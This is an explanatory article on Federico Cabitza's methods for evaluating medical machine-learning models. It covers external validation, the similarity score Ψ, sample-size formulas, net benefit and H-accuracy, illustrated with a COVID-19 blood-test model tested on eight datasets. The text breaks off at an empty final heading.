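# Federico Cabitza's methods for external validation and meaningful evaluation of medical machine learning

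## How medical prediction models are tested, and where Cabitza finds the testing weak

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms and blood results, to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Statisticians traditionally built these models by regression, but many researchers now use machine learning, in which an algorithm learns patterns from past patients' records. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for predicting the course of COVID-19. Very few models reach routine practice, in part because nobody has fairly measured how well they predict for the patients they are meant for.

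Federico Cabitza and his long-time co-author Andrea Campagner hold that most medical machine learning models are tested too weakly to justify trusting them. Cabitza heads the Laboratory of Models for Uncertainty, Decisions and Interactions at the University of Milano-Bicocca, which lists him as an associate professor of informatics. Campagner works in the same laboratory. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), he received his doctorate from the university in 2023 and became a tenure-track assistant professor there in November 2025.

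### What the scores measure

In an invented group of 100 patients, 10 have the disease, a prevalence of 10%. The model gives each patient a probability of having the disease. Someone must then choose a decision threshold, the probability above which doctors treat a case as positive. The table shows possible results at two thresholds, and the results of a program that classifies every patient as negative.

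| | Ill patients flagged (of 10) | Healthy patients flagged (of 90) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 98% | 94% | 79% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 9 | 18 | 90% | 80% | 81% | 85% |
| Nobody flagged | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 90% | 50% |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model flags, specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears, and accuracy is the share of all patients that it classifies correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Clearing every patient would give 90% accuracy, higher than the model's accuracy at the lower threshold, without finding anyone who is ill. Accuracy is therefore not very informative when a disease is rare.

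The better threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that a threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each patient who needs one. Clinicians from different countries arrived at a threshold range of 5% to 40% for ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant.

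The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random ill patient gets a higher score than a random healthy one. The example contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the ill patient has the higher score in 810 of them, the AUC is 0.90, where 0.5 would be no better than chance. Because the AUC measures only how patients are ranked, it would stay at 0.90 if every predicted probability were divided by 100, even though the model would then put every patient's risk at 1% or less.

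Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, reveals that failure. Six of the eight patients with predicted probabilities above 0.5 were ill, so a well-calibrated model would have given those eight an average probability of about 0.75.

### Where the test patients come from

Any of these scores can look excellent or poor depending on which patients the researchers test the model on. In internal validation, they use cases held back from the dataset they built the model on. In temporal validation, they use patients from the same hospital at a different time, usually later. In external validation, they use data from other cohorts, sites or repositories.

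Researchers do not use the term "validation" consistently. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) classifies temporal validation as external validation, while *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* (2022) ranks it as a weak form. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (2019) gives one reason for the low ranking. A new site has different patients and different habits of measuring and interpreting, so its data usually differ more from the original data than data from a later year at the same hospital would. Machine learning researchers add to the confusion by using "validation set" for the cases on which they tune a model.

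Models tend to score too high when tested on the data used to develop them. One cause is overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data along with the real ones. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with records of 20,207 trauma patients, predicting death from 14 variables, 10 of which were noise. With all the data, the AUC was 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested each on the same sample, the AUC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1.

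Testing a model on held-back cases prevents the crudest form of inflated accuracy, provided those cases play no part in building the model. Often they do. In data leakage, information from the test cases reaches the model beforehand, as when one scan of a patient is used for training and another for testing. Model selection can inflate results less obviously. Suppose a team tries 20 models, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 100 held-back cases and reports the best result. If the models' errors were independent, chance alone would raise the best score to about 87%. In *The Importance of Being External*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2021) blame both practices for highly inflated estimates.

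Even a flawless internal test covers only one set of machines, one population and one period. Laboratories elsewhere use different analysers, normal ranges for blood values differ between ethnic groups, and the same disease can present differently, as the team found when it tested a COVID-19 blood-test model on data from three continents. Commercial products have the same problem. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a scoping review of September 2026, cites a widely deployed sepsis model whose performance fell when researchers tested it at new institutions.

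### From the 2019 essay to the 2026 editorial

Cabitza first set out the wider argument with the physician Jean-David Zeitoun in *The proof of the pudding* (2019). Their evidence was a count of 516 studies published in the first half of 2018 on AI for reading medical images. Only 31 of them, or 6%, had validated their algorithms externally.

Cabitza and his colleagues distinguished four kinds of validity. A system has statistical validity if it scores well on held-back cases, and relational validity if doctors can make sense of its output and fit it into their work. It has pragmatic validity if it stays accurate on real data in several settings, and ecological validity if it stays useful there, judged partly by its effects on the skills and jobs of the staff. Their example was Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Its developers had trained it on clear retinal photographs and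 were struggling to make it work on poorer ones at an eye hospital in India.

In their view, a well-run study could settle statistical and relational validity permanently, but pragmatic and ecological validity need continued monitoring because practice and inputs change. They adopted the term "technovigilance" for this monitoring, modelled on the surveillance of drugs already on the market. The essay is mostly an argument about what should count as proof, and apart from the count of imaging studies, it contains little about how often models fail.

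In June 2026 Cabitza returned to the subject with three other researchers, including Jurman, in *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, an editorial in the *International Journal of Medical Informatics*. They focus more narrowly on method, attributing the problem to six faults in the usual way of building and testing models.

The most basic weakness is unreliable labels. Developers train and test models using the recorded diagnosis as ground truth, but many diagnoses rest on one expert's reading, and even laboratory values vary with how the sample is handled. If 5 of the 100 labels in the example were wrong, a model that was right about every patient would score 95%, and a model that had learned the experts' mistakes could score higher. The editorial cites studies of disagreement among specialists as evidence, including a well-known one of pathologists reading breast biopsies,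 but gives no count of how many models depend on a single expert's labels.

Cabitza's most disputable advice concerns the use of clinically irrelevant thresholds. He and his colleagues object that the AUC covers all thresholds as if they were equally relevant, whereas doctors work within a range that reflects how they weigh a missed illness against a needless treatment. They call evaluation on the global AUC misleading and would choose models by a "local AUROC" within that range, or by average net benefit (a score that credits correct detections and subtracts a penalty for false alarms) over the same range.

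Van Calster and colleagues agree that thresholds need medical reasons and that no AUC value proves a model useful. But they see no grounds for calling the AUC misleading, because it is meant to measure how well a model separates ill from healthy patients. They also reject the partial AUC, which is similar to the local AUROC and uses only the part of the curve with tolerable sensitivity or specificity. They argue that it mixes separation with the consequences of wrong classifications and has no basis in decision theory. This objection seems to weaken the editorial's case for a local AUROC but not its case for net benefit.

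Some scores change with prevalence even when sensitivity and specificity do not. If the model in the example, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, is used in a screening programme where 10 people in 1,000 are ill, it still finds nine of them but also flags 198 healthy people. The share of flagged people who are ill drops from one in three to one in 23. The editorial's list of unstable scores includes the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four kinds of right and wrong answer in one number. Giuseppe Jurman, who co-wrote the editorial, had defended this score in a 2021 paper as more reliable than balanced accuracy. The editorial recommends reporting results across a range of plausible prevalences, calculated from sensitivity and specificity. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay constant, but the paper it cites on instability, by Leeflang and colleagues,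 is about how they too vary with prevalence.

The editorial also recommends calibration as a more robust and transportable property. This is hard to reconcile with the experience of Collins and colleagues, who write that a model that does poorly on new data is more likely to have lost calibration than discrimination.

Cabitza and colleagues complain that papers usually report performance figures as exact numbers, without uncertainty intervals, and rank models by them. If a model finds nine of ten ill patients, its sensitivity is 90%, but with so few patients the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 60% to 98%. A rival model that found eight could easily be the better one. The statistical point is beyond dispute. As evidence that the habit is common, the editorial cites a paper on sample sizes and a reporting guideline, neither of which is a survey of the practice.

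The editorial criticizes improper external validation, in which many teams test a model on a split of their own data, or on later but otherwise similar patients, and learn little about how it would perform at other hospitals. It advises readers to treat the resulting scores as upper bounds. That is a sensible caution, but it has exceptions. In a COVID-19 study by Cabitza's own team, the model did better at one outside Italian hospital than on its original test set.

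Collins and colleagues disagree about timing. They consider external validation wasteful while a model is still being developed. They advise teams with data from several hospitals to use all of it to build the model, and to check the method by leaving out one hospital at a time. They say later studies should then test the model on new, representative data.

The last fault is neglect of change over time. Diagnostic criteria, laboratory technology and patient populations all change, so a model fitted to old records can get worse after a hospital adopts it. The editorial cites research on models for acute kidney injury whose calibration drifted, and recommends temporal validation, recalibration and monitoring, much as Cabitza and Zeitoun did in 2019. It states that most development pipelines omit these steps but gives no count.

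### How often researchers validate externally

Cabitza had published numbers for two of the faults a year earlier in *Show and tell* (Marconi and Cabitza, 2025), a review written with Luca Marconi, a colleague at Milano-Bicocca. In April 2024 they searched Scopus for articles published from 2010 to 2023 in nine leading medical informatics journals. For each journal, they counted the articles that mentioned machine learning or deep learning, then how many of those also mentioned external validation, how many mentioned uncertainty quantification (methods for stating how much uncertainty there is in a model or a score), and how many mentioned both.

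Of 6,459 machine learning articles, 239 (3.7%) matched external validation, 17 (0.3%) matched uncertainty quantification, and one matched both. *Lancet Digital Health* had 51 matches for external validation among 234 articles (21.8%), while the *Journal of Medical Systems* had 3 among 322. The *International Journal of Medical Informatics*, where Cabitza used to be an associate editor according to his Fondazione Bruno Kessler profile, had 25 among 324. Of the 239 external validation matches, 232 came from the last five years of the period.

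These figures count articles that used certain phrases in the title, abstract or keyword list. They would miss a team that tested its model on "an independent cohort from a second hospital" unless it also used "external validation", "externally" or "external dataset", but would include an article that only called for external validation. The total also includes articles that had no model to validate, because Marconi and Cabitza did not filter out reviews and editorials. So 3.7% may well be too low as a rate for new models.

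The 0.3% figure is even less reliable. It comes from a search for "uncertainty quantification", "uncertainty management" and "uncertainty evaluation", and an ordinary confidence interval around an AUC matches none of these terms. The figure therefore can't support the editorial's complaint about missing intervals.

Other counts suggest that the low rate of external validation is roughly right. Of the imaging studies from 2018, 6% had external validation. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, which covers a broader range of applications, found external or multicentre validation in 15 records (5.5%) and randomized evaluation in 16.

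### Are almost all of the models wrong?

The editorial's title refers to "almost all" models, its main text to "most" and its abstract to "many". Cabitza and colleagues also use "wrong" in a milder sense than the word suggests. They call the models methodologically fragile, and often wrong in ways that make clinical use unreliable. This criticism concerns the evidence behind the predictions as much as the predictions themselves.

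The title is close to what the counts show if it is read as a claim about evidence, particularly about external validation. More than nine in ten of the publications surveyed gave no sign of a test on outside data. The editorial also cites evidence for disagreement among experts, decay over time, and the small number of models tested prospectively. The authors rely on their own judgement for how many models have bad labels or badly chosen thresholds. That judgement is informed by years of editing and reviewing in this field, but no study cited in the editorial has sampled models and checked each for all six faults.

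As a claim about predictions, "almost all" is stronger than the evidence supports, because an untested model may be good or bad. The closest to direct evidence comes from Marconi and Cabitza, who cite reviews of risk scores, radiology and cardiology. According to them, the reviews concluded that most models did poorly on external data or significantly worse than on internal data. Doing worse does not always mean doing poorly, since a model whose AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.80 at a new hospital may still help the doctors there. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* warns that a favourable external result does not prove a model valid everywhere. An unfavourable result is similarly limited to places like the one where the model failed.

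## Judging an external validation by the size and similarity of its data

A model can pass an external validation because the new patients closely resemble those used to develop it, or pass or fail by luck because the sample is small. In *The Importance of Being External* (2021), Cabitza and colleagues proposed a check for both problems and applied it to their COVID-19 blood-test model. They call it meta-validation because it tests whether a validation is itself sound. It combines the degree of correspondence (Ψ), which scores the similarity of two datasets, with a minimum sample size, the number of cases a validation set needs for an estimate of a chosen precision.

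### How Ψ compares two datasets

Ordinary tests compare two hospitals' patients one variable at a time, for instance by age. Ψ covers all the variables at once by treating each patient as a point in space and looking at the distances between points. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of patients in the training set.
2. For each patient in the external set, find the most similar training patient. Remove those training patients and put the external patients in their place.
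3. Compute all the distances again and measure how far their distribution has moved. The team uses the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions.
4. Run a permutation test, which shuffles the data at random many times and counts how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large. That share is a p-value, and it is Ψ.

Suppose age is the only variable and the training patients are 30, 40, 50 and 60 years old. The average distance between two of them is 16.7 years. New patients aged 41 and 59 would replace the 40-year-old and the 60-year-old, and the average would fall only slightly, to 16. New patients aged 75 and 90 would both have the 60-year-old as their nearest neighbour. If they replaced that patient, the average would rise to 31, and Ψ would be lower.

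Cabitza and colleagues attach labels to the scores:

| Ψ | Similarity |
|---|---|
| below 0.001 | extremely low |
| 0.001–0.2 | low |
| 0.21–0.4 | slight |
| 0.41–0.6 | moderate |
| 0.61–0.8 | substantial |
| 0.81–1 | essential |

Cabitza and his colleagues advise readers to be wary of a validation on data with a Ψ above 0.6, since it shows little about how the model would perform elsewhere. They consider good performance on data with a Ψ below 0.4 a reliable, conservative estimate.

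### How many patients are enough

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to show how misleading small validation sets can be. They took a model of deterioration in COVID-19 patients, assumed its probabilities were exactly right, and drew 100 random samples of 100 patients. For patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk on the calibration curves ranged from about 0% to 30%. A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. Riley and colleagues prefer to calculate the sample size from the precision researchers want.

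For the AUC, this means starting from its standard error (SE), which measures how much the estimate would vary from sample to sample. Riley and colleagues use a formula by Newcombe, in which C is the AUC, N the number of patients and φ the share who are ill:

SE² = C(1 − C) × [1 + (N/2 − 1) × d] ÷ [N² × φ × (1 − φ)]

where d = (1 − C)/(2 − C) + C/(1 + C)

The Spanish dataset in the COVID-19 study had 120 cases, 78 of them positive, and the model's AUC there was 0.66. This gives a φ of 0.65, a d of 0.651 and a standard error of about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC, is roughly 0.56 to 0.76, so the model could have been little better than chance in Spain or as good as many published models.

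A typical target is an interval 0.1 wide, which requires a standard error of 0.0255. Riley's team found the necessary N by trying one value after another, because they thought nobody could rearrange the formula. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size*, showed that it can be done:

N = [Ad + √(A²d² + 16A(1 − d))] ÷ 4

where A = C(1 − C) ÷ [SE² × φ × (1 − φ)]

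For the Spanish set, this gives about 495 patients, four times as many as it had. A study needs far more patients when the disease is rare. With an AUC of 0.8, it needs 302 patients if half of them are ill, but 4,252 if only 1.8% are.

Cabitza and colleagues set similar minimums for the standardized net benefit (net benefit divided by prevalence) and for the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probability and outcome). They use the Brier score to measure calibration, although it also reflects discrimination.

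Cabitza and colleagues enter the AUC they observed in the validation set into the AUC formula. The weakness of this approach is that a very high AUC reduces the sample size required to validate it. At the AUC of 0.98 that their model achieved in Bergamo, about 34 patients would seem to be enough. Riley and colleagues instead enter the AUC they expect before the study begins. This is itself a guess, and *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) notes that the formulas take a single assumed value for each measure.

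### An internal rehearsal and an external test

The developers first split their own data many times into training and test portions, and for each split compute Ψ and a score such as balanced accuracy. They then fit a straight line relating the two. A strong correlation means the model's performance depends on new patients resembling the old ones. Cabitza and colleagues call a correlation below 0.1 negligible, and use 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as the lower limits of moderate, strong and very strong. The upper half of their "potential robustness diagram" plots the splits, and the lower half places the fitted line among regions for these strengths.

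The next step needs at least one outside dataset, and preferably several. The "external performance diagram", which the team's online tool can now draw, has separate panels for AUC, net benefit and Brier score, each with similarity on the vertical axis and performance on the horizontal axis. Each dataset appears as an ellipse whose width shows the 95% confidence interval and whose shade shows whether the dataset reaches the minimum sample size. Datasets in the bottom right corner are the most encouraging, because the model did well on unfamiliar patients.

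### The COVID-19 study

The team tried the method on a support vector machine (a standard classifier) that diagnoses COVID-19 from 21 variables. Most are blood counts, and the others include age, sex and whether the patient had symptoms suggesting COVID-19. The 1,736 training cases came from two Milan hospitals in the spring of 2020: San Raffaele, a large general hospital that the first wave hit hard, and Galeazzi, which specializes in orthopaedics.

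In 100 random splits of these data, balanced accuracy averaged 0.76 and Ψ averaged 0.43. The team added two deliberate splits, one testing on San Raffaele's patients from May and one on Galeazzi's. The correlation between similarity and balanced accuracy was 0.38, which is moderate on their scale. But the effect was small, with fitted balanced accuracy rising by only 0.03 as Ψ goes from 0 to 1. Similarity accounts for 14% of the variation in balanced accuracy.

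They then tested the model on eight external datasets from three continents.

| Dataset | Cases (share positive) | Ψ | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desio, Italy | 337 (48%) | 0.439 | 0.97 | 91% | 89% |
| Bergamo, Italy | 249 (42%) | 0.445 | 0.98 | 84% | 99% |
| San Raffaele, November 2020 | 224 (53%) | 0.447 | 0.89 | 85% | 77% |
| Cartagena, Spain | 120 (65%) | 0.315 | 0.66 | 60% | 81% |
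| Brazil-1, private clinics | 1,301 (27%) | 0.341 | 0.75 | 29% | 95% |
| Brazil-2, São Paulo hospital | 2,335 (16%) | 0.444 | 0.83 | 31% | 97% |
| Brazil-3, São Paulo hospital | 345 (97%) | 0.348 | 0.80 | 37% | 91% |
| Addis Ababa, Ethiopia | 400 (50%) | 0.323 | 0.87 | 66% | 90% |

Cabitza and colleagues concluded that the model was externally valid but that hospitals with different patients should be cautious. They point out that a single dataset could easily have misled them. They would have reported a clear success if they had used only the Bergamo data, where accuracy was 93%, but any claim of success would have seemed inflated if they had used only the Spanish data, where it was 68%. Their method helps here because it classifies the Spanish set as too small for all three measures. The poor result there is a reason to collect more data before rejecting the model.

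Size alone can also be misleading. Brazil-3 has almost three times as many cases as the Spanish set, but only 11 of its patients were negative. Newcombe's formula gives it a standard error of 0.07 and an interval from about 0.67 to 0.93, which is wider than the Spanish set's interval.

Across the eight datasets, the correlation between Ψ and AUC was 0.74, which the team calls very strong. It is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the correlations with net benefit and the Brier score are not. The AUC result is fragile. Recalculating from the published table gives a correlation of 0.64 without the Spanish set, and 0.52 when balanced accuracy, which the team used for the internal splits, replaces AUC. Neither is significant with so few datasets.

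Two of the datasets are weaker tests than they look. The November patients came from San Raffaele, one of the training hospitals, so testing on them was a temporal validation, which Cabitza and colleagues criticize in the June 2026 editorial.

The Ethiopian result impressed the team because those patients were among the least similar to the training set. But age was missing for every negative patient there, and Cabitza and colleagues published the data for positive and negative patients in separate spreadsheets. If staff recorded the two groups differently, the model may have picked up that difference along with the disease.

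### Does Ψ measure similarity?

A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data. With enough patients, even a trivial difference between two hospitals gives a p-value near zero, while in a small sample a large difference may go undetected. This makes it hard to compare two values of Ψ when one dataset has 120 patients and the other 2,335.

The random splits show a more basic problem, which Cabitza and colleagues do not discuss. If two datasets come from the same source, a p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5. The random splits came from the same source, and their average of 0.43 was close to that. The confidence interval of ±0.06 is also about what 100 such random values would produce. So a random part of the training data could fall in almost any band from "low" to "essential" by luck. Yet when Cabitza and his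 co-authors introduced Ψ in 2020, they wrote that a good measure should be close to 1 for two almost equivalent distributions. A random sample of knee scans scored 1.00 against the rest of its collection.

"Moderate" similarity may therefore mean that the test can't tell two datasets apart. Natali, Campagner and Cabitza, in *Answering the Call to Go Beyond Accuracy*, treat a Ψ below 0.05 as significant evidence that two datasets have different distributions. By that standard, none of the eight external sets differs significantly from the training data, not even those from Brazil and Ethiopia. But failing to find a difference is much weaker than having evidence of similarity.

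Brazil-2 has a Ψ of 0.444, almost the same as Bergamo's, yet the model found only 31% of the infected patients in Brazil-2, against 84% in Bergamo. All the Brazilian records lacked information on suspicious symptoms, one of the most important variables. The model fills such gaps with values from similar patients. If the team did the same before computing Ψ, the filled-in values would have made the Brazilian patients look more like the Milanese ones. The AUC was still 0.83, so the model ranked patients fairly well, and a lower decision threshold would have caught more of the infected. The failure does show up in the net benefit panel of the external performance diagram, where Brazil-2 has the lowest score.

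Cabitza and colleagues admit part of this problem. They write that Ψ doesn't show which variables drive the score, and suggest that later versions should account for how well each variable predicts the disease. They also say that the sample-size formulas ignore the model's complexity and the number of variables, and that the internal step checks only for straight-line relationships. Natali and colleagues add that measuring similarity across many variables is an open research problem, and that other methods might give significantly different scores.

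*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) presents one alternative, which uses a generative model to estimate similarity for each patient. The motive is close to Cabitza's. When a model does worse on external data, it is hard to tell whether the model is flawed or was tested on patients it was never meant for.

### When has a model passed?

*The Importance of Being External* gives two different rules for success. In the methods section, a model is valid and robust if its AUC is at least acceptable (above 0.7) on data with slight similarity or less. In the discussion, a validation succeeds if the model's AUC is at least good (above 0.8) on most of the datasets with moderate similarity or more.

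The COVID-19 model meets both standards for AUC, but a model that worked only on patients like those in its training set could satisfy the rule in the discussion and fail the one in the methods section. Cabitza and colleagues also require an acceptable result on only one dataset when they apply the methods rule. A team that tests on more datasets therefore has more chances to pass, even if its model does badly on all but one.

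Cabitza and his colleagues end with four recommendations. The first is to do an external validation. Teams that can't should test on the most dissimilar held-back data they can find, or report the average score on the most dissimilar fifth of their test splits. Teams that have external data should distrust the result if the data's similarity is substantial or the sample is too small. The last recommendation is to "do an external validation, even if you won't like the results".

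The fallback for teams without outside data is a weak test if they split their data at random. Going by the fitted line in the COVID-19 study, choosing the most dissimilar fifth would have lowered balanced accuracy by about one percentage point, which would have given no warning of the missed infections in Brazil. Holding out a whole hospital, as Collins and colleagues advise, is a harder test.

### Two hospitals less than 20 kilometres apart

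Cabitza discussed the Milan hospitals again in a position paper with Federico Pennestrì, a researcher at Galeazzi. Pennestrì et al. (2025) warn that hospitals near each other may not have similar patients. A central hospital with COVID-19 wards sees severe cases, whereas an orthopaedic hospital finds the infection in people who came for surgery. A model trained on one group could mislead doctors treating the other, even though the hospitals are less than 20 kilometres apart.

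They present no new data, but in the 2021 study the Galeazzi patients had a Ψ of 0.1 against the rest of the training set, lower than that of any external dataset, including the one from Ethiopia. This suggests that Ψ can detect a real difference between groups of patients. The model's accuracy on these patients was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.76 on the splits, but with only 58 patients, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

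Pennestrì et al. want regulators to require validation at several sites before any system goes into wide use, and audits afterwards. They also develop the 2019 idea of technovigilance into a programme in which committees of experts would review each system's performance, developers would validate every update externally, and hospitals would report failures to regulators.

### Should local testing replace external validation?

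Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, accept that models behave differently from place to place, but conclude that hospitals should repeatedly test models on their own data instead of relying on external validation. They argue that researchers usually choose external datasets because they are available, and that success on a few of them proves little about the next hospital. Many models also rely on information about how a hospital operates, so they would want to know how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Futoma, Simons and colleagues, in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, had already warned that focusing on broad generalisability can make people overlook models that would be useful in one place.

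Youssef and colleagues propose that each hospital test a model on its own past records, then run it in "silent mode", comparing the model's output with what happened to patients without showing that output to doctors. Staff would then adjust the model to local data and repeat the tests for as long as they used it. The proposal borrows from machine learning operations (MLOps), the routine of monitoring and retraining models in use.

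Cabitza's position has moved closer to theirs. The June 2026 editorial calls MLOps essential for clinical use, but it also asks leading journals to require external validation, as Marconi and Cabitza had done a year earlier. The two kinds of test can serve different purposes, since journals and regulators have to judge models before most hospitals have tried them, while a hospital has to know whether a model works for its own patients. *Generalization in medical AI* (2023) treats recurring local validation as a further level for places that have their own data and diagnoses to test against. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* also recommends testing repeatedly and in many places.

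The case for replacing external validation altogether is weakest at small hospitals. By Riley's method, testing a model with an AUC of 0.7 for a condition that affects 10% of patients takes 1,154 patients to get a confidence interval 0.1 wide. A hospital with 120 suitable patients would get an estimate as imprecise as the Spanish one. Repeating the test every year would not help much if each round were that small.

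Local testing removes most of the need for a similarity score, because the test patients are the ones the model will serve. Cabitza and colleagues suggested using Ψ earlier, when a hospital is considering a product. The hospital could ask the vendor to compare its training data with a sample of local patients, and treat the advertised accuracy with extreme caution if the two were too dissimilar. A low Ψ would be a useful warning, but given the Brazil-2 result, a high one should not reassure the hospital much.

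## Scoring a model by the value of its decisions

The COVID-19 model did badly on Brazil-2, the dataset from a São Paulo hospital with 375 positive and 1,960 negative patients, but its accuracy barely shows this. With a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 97%, the model found about 116 of the infected patients, missed 259 and flagged 59 people who were not infected. Its accuracy was 86%, compared with 84% for calling every patient negative.

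Net benefit, which Van Calster and colleagues describe as the most common measure of clinical utility in studies of prediction models, puts a price on false alarms:

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here N is the number of patients and t is the decision threshold. The last factor is the weight of a false alarm relative to a correct detection. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct detection, and at 50% one false alarm is enough. Flagging nobody always scores zero, so a useful model has to score above zero and also higher than flagging everybody.

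At a threshold of 0.5, Brazil-2 gives (116 − 59) ÷ 2,335, or 0.024, which is exactly the gap between the model's accuracy and that of calling everyone negative. Net benefit can't exceed the prevalence, φ, so researchers often divide by it to get a standardized score with a maximum of 1:

standardized net benefit = sensitivity − w × (1 − specificity)

where w = [(1 − φ) ÷ φ] × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

Brazil-2 has 5.23 negative patients for every positive one, so the model's score is 0.31 − 5.23 × 0.03, or about 0.15, which means it delivered about 15% of the benefit of a perfect test.

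Cabitza and colleagues published the same figure in 2021, so they evidently used a threshold of 0.5, which treats a missed infection and a false alarm as equally harmful. In their June 2026 editorial, they call 0.5 an arbitrary cut-off that rarely matches the choices doctors face. A hospital in a pandemic might accept isolating nine uninfected patients to catch one infected patient. With that weighting, the same classifications would score 0.29, but isolating every patient would score 0.42. In practice, the hospital would also lower the model's cut-off to 10%, which would catch more infections and cause more false alarms.

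### H-accuracy

Net benefit treats all infected patients alike, however easy or hard they are to diagnose. Cabitza and Campagner (2019), in *Who wants accurate models?*, had already proposed a score that also covers the difficulty of each case and the model's confidence. They called it H-accuracy (Ha). For two classes it is:

Ha = p₁ × S₁ + p₀ × S₀

where S = Σ(d × σ) ÷ Σd, calculated separately for ill patients (S₁) and healthy ones (S₀)

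The priorities p₁ and p₀ add up to 1 and express how much users care about classifying each group correctly. The difficulty d, between 0 and 1, gives hard cases more influence. The credit σ is 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right answer if the model's confidence is above a chosen level, τ. Below that level, a right answer gets a credit of (confidence − 0.5) ÷ (τ − 0.5). If τ is 0.75, a right answer given with 60% confidence gets 0.4.

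With equal priorities, equal difficulties and a τ of 0.5, S₁ is the sensitivity and S₀ is the specificity, so H-accuracy equals balanced accuracy. If the priorities instead match the shares of ill and healthy patients, H-accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

Cabitza and Campagner also proved that H-accuracy can be made equal to a rescaled net benefit. To do this, they keep the difficulties equal, give full credit whenever the predicted probability falls on the correct side of the decision threshold t, and set p₁ in proportion to (1 − t)φ and p₀ in proportion to t(1 − φ). But the two thresholds normally mean different things. In net benefit, t is the risk at which doctors should act, while τ is how sure the model has to be of either answer, and raising it can only lower the score.

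### Asking doctors for the weights

Cabitza and Campagner ran two studies at Galeazzi, the orthopaedic hospital in Milan, to find out what the weights should be. In the first, they asked 31 doctors what they wanted from a diagnostic model. Models tuned for sensitivity and for specificity each appealed to 37%, and a balanced one to only 11%. (These percentages would fit 27 answers better than 31.) On average, the doctors wanted an accuracy of at least 93.8%, and almost ten percentage points less for a model that predicts a patient's future health.

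In the second study, 13 radiologists looked for ligament and meniscus tears in 417 knee scans from a Stanford collection, and rated their confidence and the difficulty of each scan. Cabitza and Campagner doubted that radiologists would agree on what "very difficult" meant, so they used a four-level difficulty scale based on who could read the scan correctly, from most non-specialist doctors up to most subspecialists. They then scored a neural network on the same scans.

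| What the score emphasizes | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary and balanced accuracy) | 0.84 |
| Healthy knees, with a priority of 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Injured knees, with a priority of 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Confidence, with full credit above 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Confidence, with full credit only at 1 | 0.69 |
| Difficulty, with hard scans weighted more | 0.77 |
| Difficulty, with only the harder half counted | 0.73 |
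| Priority, confidence and difficulty combined | 0.76 |

The most useful result is the model's score of 0.73 on the harder half of the cases. Since it scored 0.84 overall, it must have scored roughly 0.95 on the easier half, the only half where it met the doctors' minimum. Cabitza and Campagner argue that doctors can overrule bad advice on easy cases, but they need help on hard ones and are more likely to follow a wrong suggestion.

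Priority made little difference because the network was about equally good at both kinds of knee. It matters much more when a model is much better at one class than the other. On Brazil-2, with the other weights left neutral, raising the priority of infected patients from 0.25 to 0.75 would cut the score from 0.81 to 0.48.

It therefore matters who sets the weights, and a few dozen doctors from one hospital are a narrow sample. Cabitza and Campagner also derived a priority from the radiologists' results by dividing their average sensitivity by the sum of their average sensitivity and specificity, which gave injured knees a priority of 0.48. This method confuses skill with preference, since radiologists who miss tears that are hard to see would appear not to care about finding them.

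Evaluators also have to choose how many scans to count as hard. Cabitza and Campagner counted half, but they mention a third and a fifth as alternatives and call the right share an open question. Hard scans are the most likely to have wrong labels, so giving them more weight also gives label errors more weight.

These choices undercut one of the paper's aims. Cabitza and Campagner wanted the medical community to settle on a few measures, ideally one, so that it could compare models fairly. If two hospitals each set their own priorities and difficulties, nobody could compare their H-accuracy scores. Net benefit also depends on a judgement about harm, but its only subjective input is the threshold, and researchers can plot net benefit for a range of thresholds.

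The confidence weight has a more basic flaw. A right answer gets less credit when the model's confidence is low, but the penalty for a wrong answer is the same at any confidence level, so overstating confidence always raises the score. If the knee network had rounded every probability to 0 or 1, its score would have risen from 0.69 to 0.84, even though its answers would have been no more accurate.

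Sayin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and recomputing the value of machine learning models*, avoid this by charging for errors. They assume that a person takes over whenever the model's confidence is too low:

value = (1 − ρ) × [α − k(1 − α)]

Here ρ is the share of cases the model leaves to a person, α is its accuracy on the rest, and k is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the good of a right one. Choosing a model by accuracy amounts to setting k to zero. If k were 6, the knee network would have a value of −0.12 when used on every scan, which is worse than having no model.

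### Weighted utility

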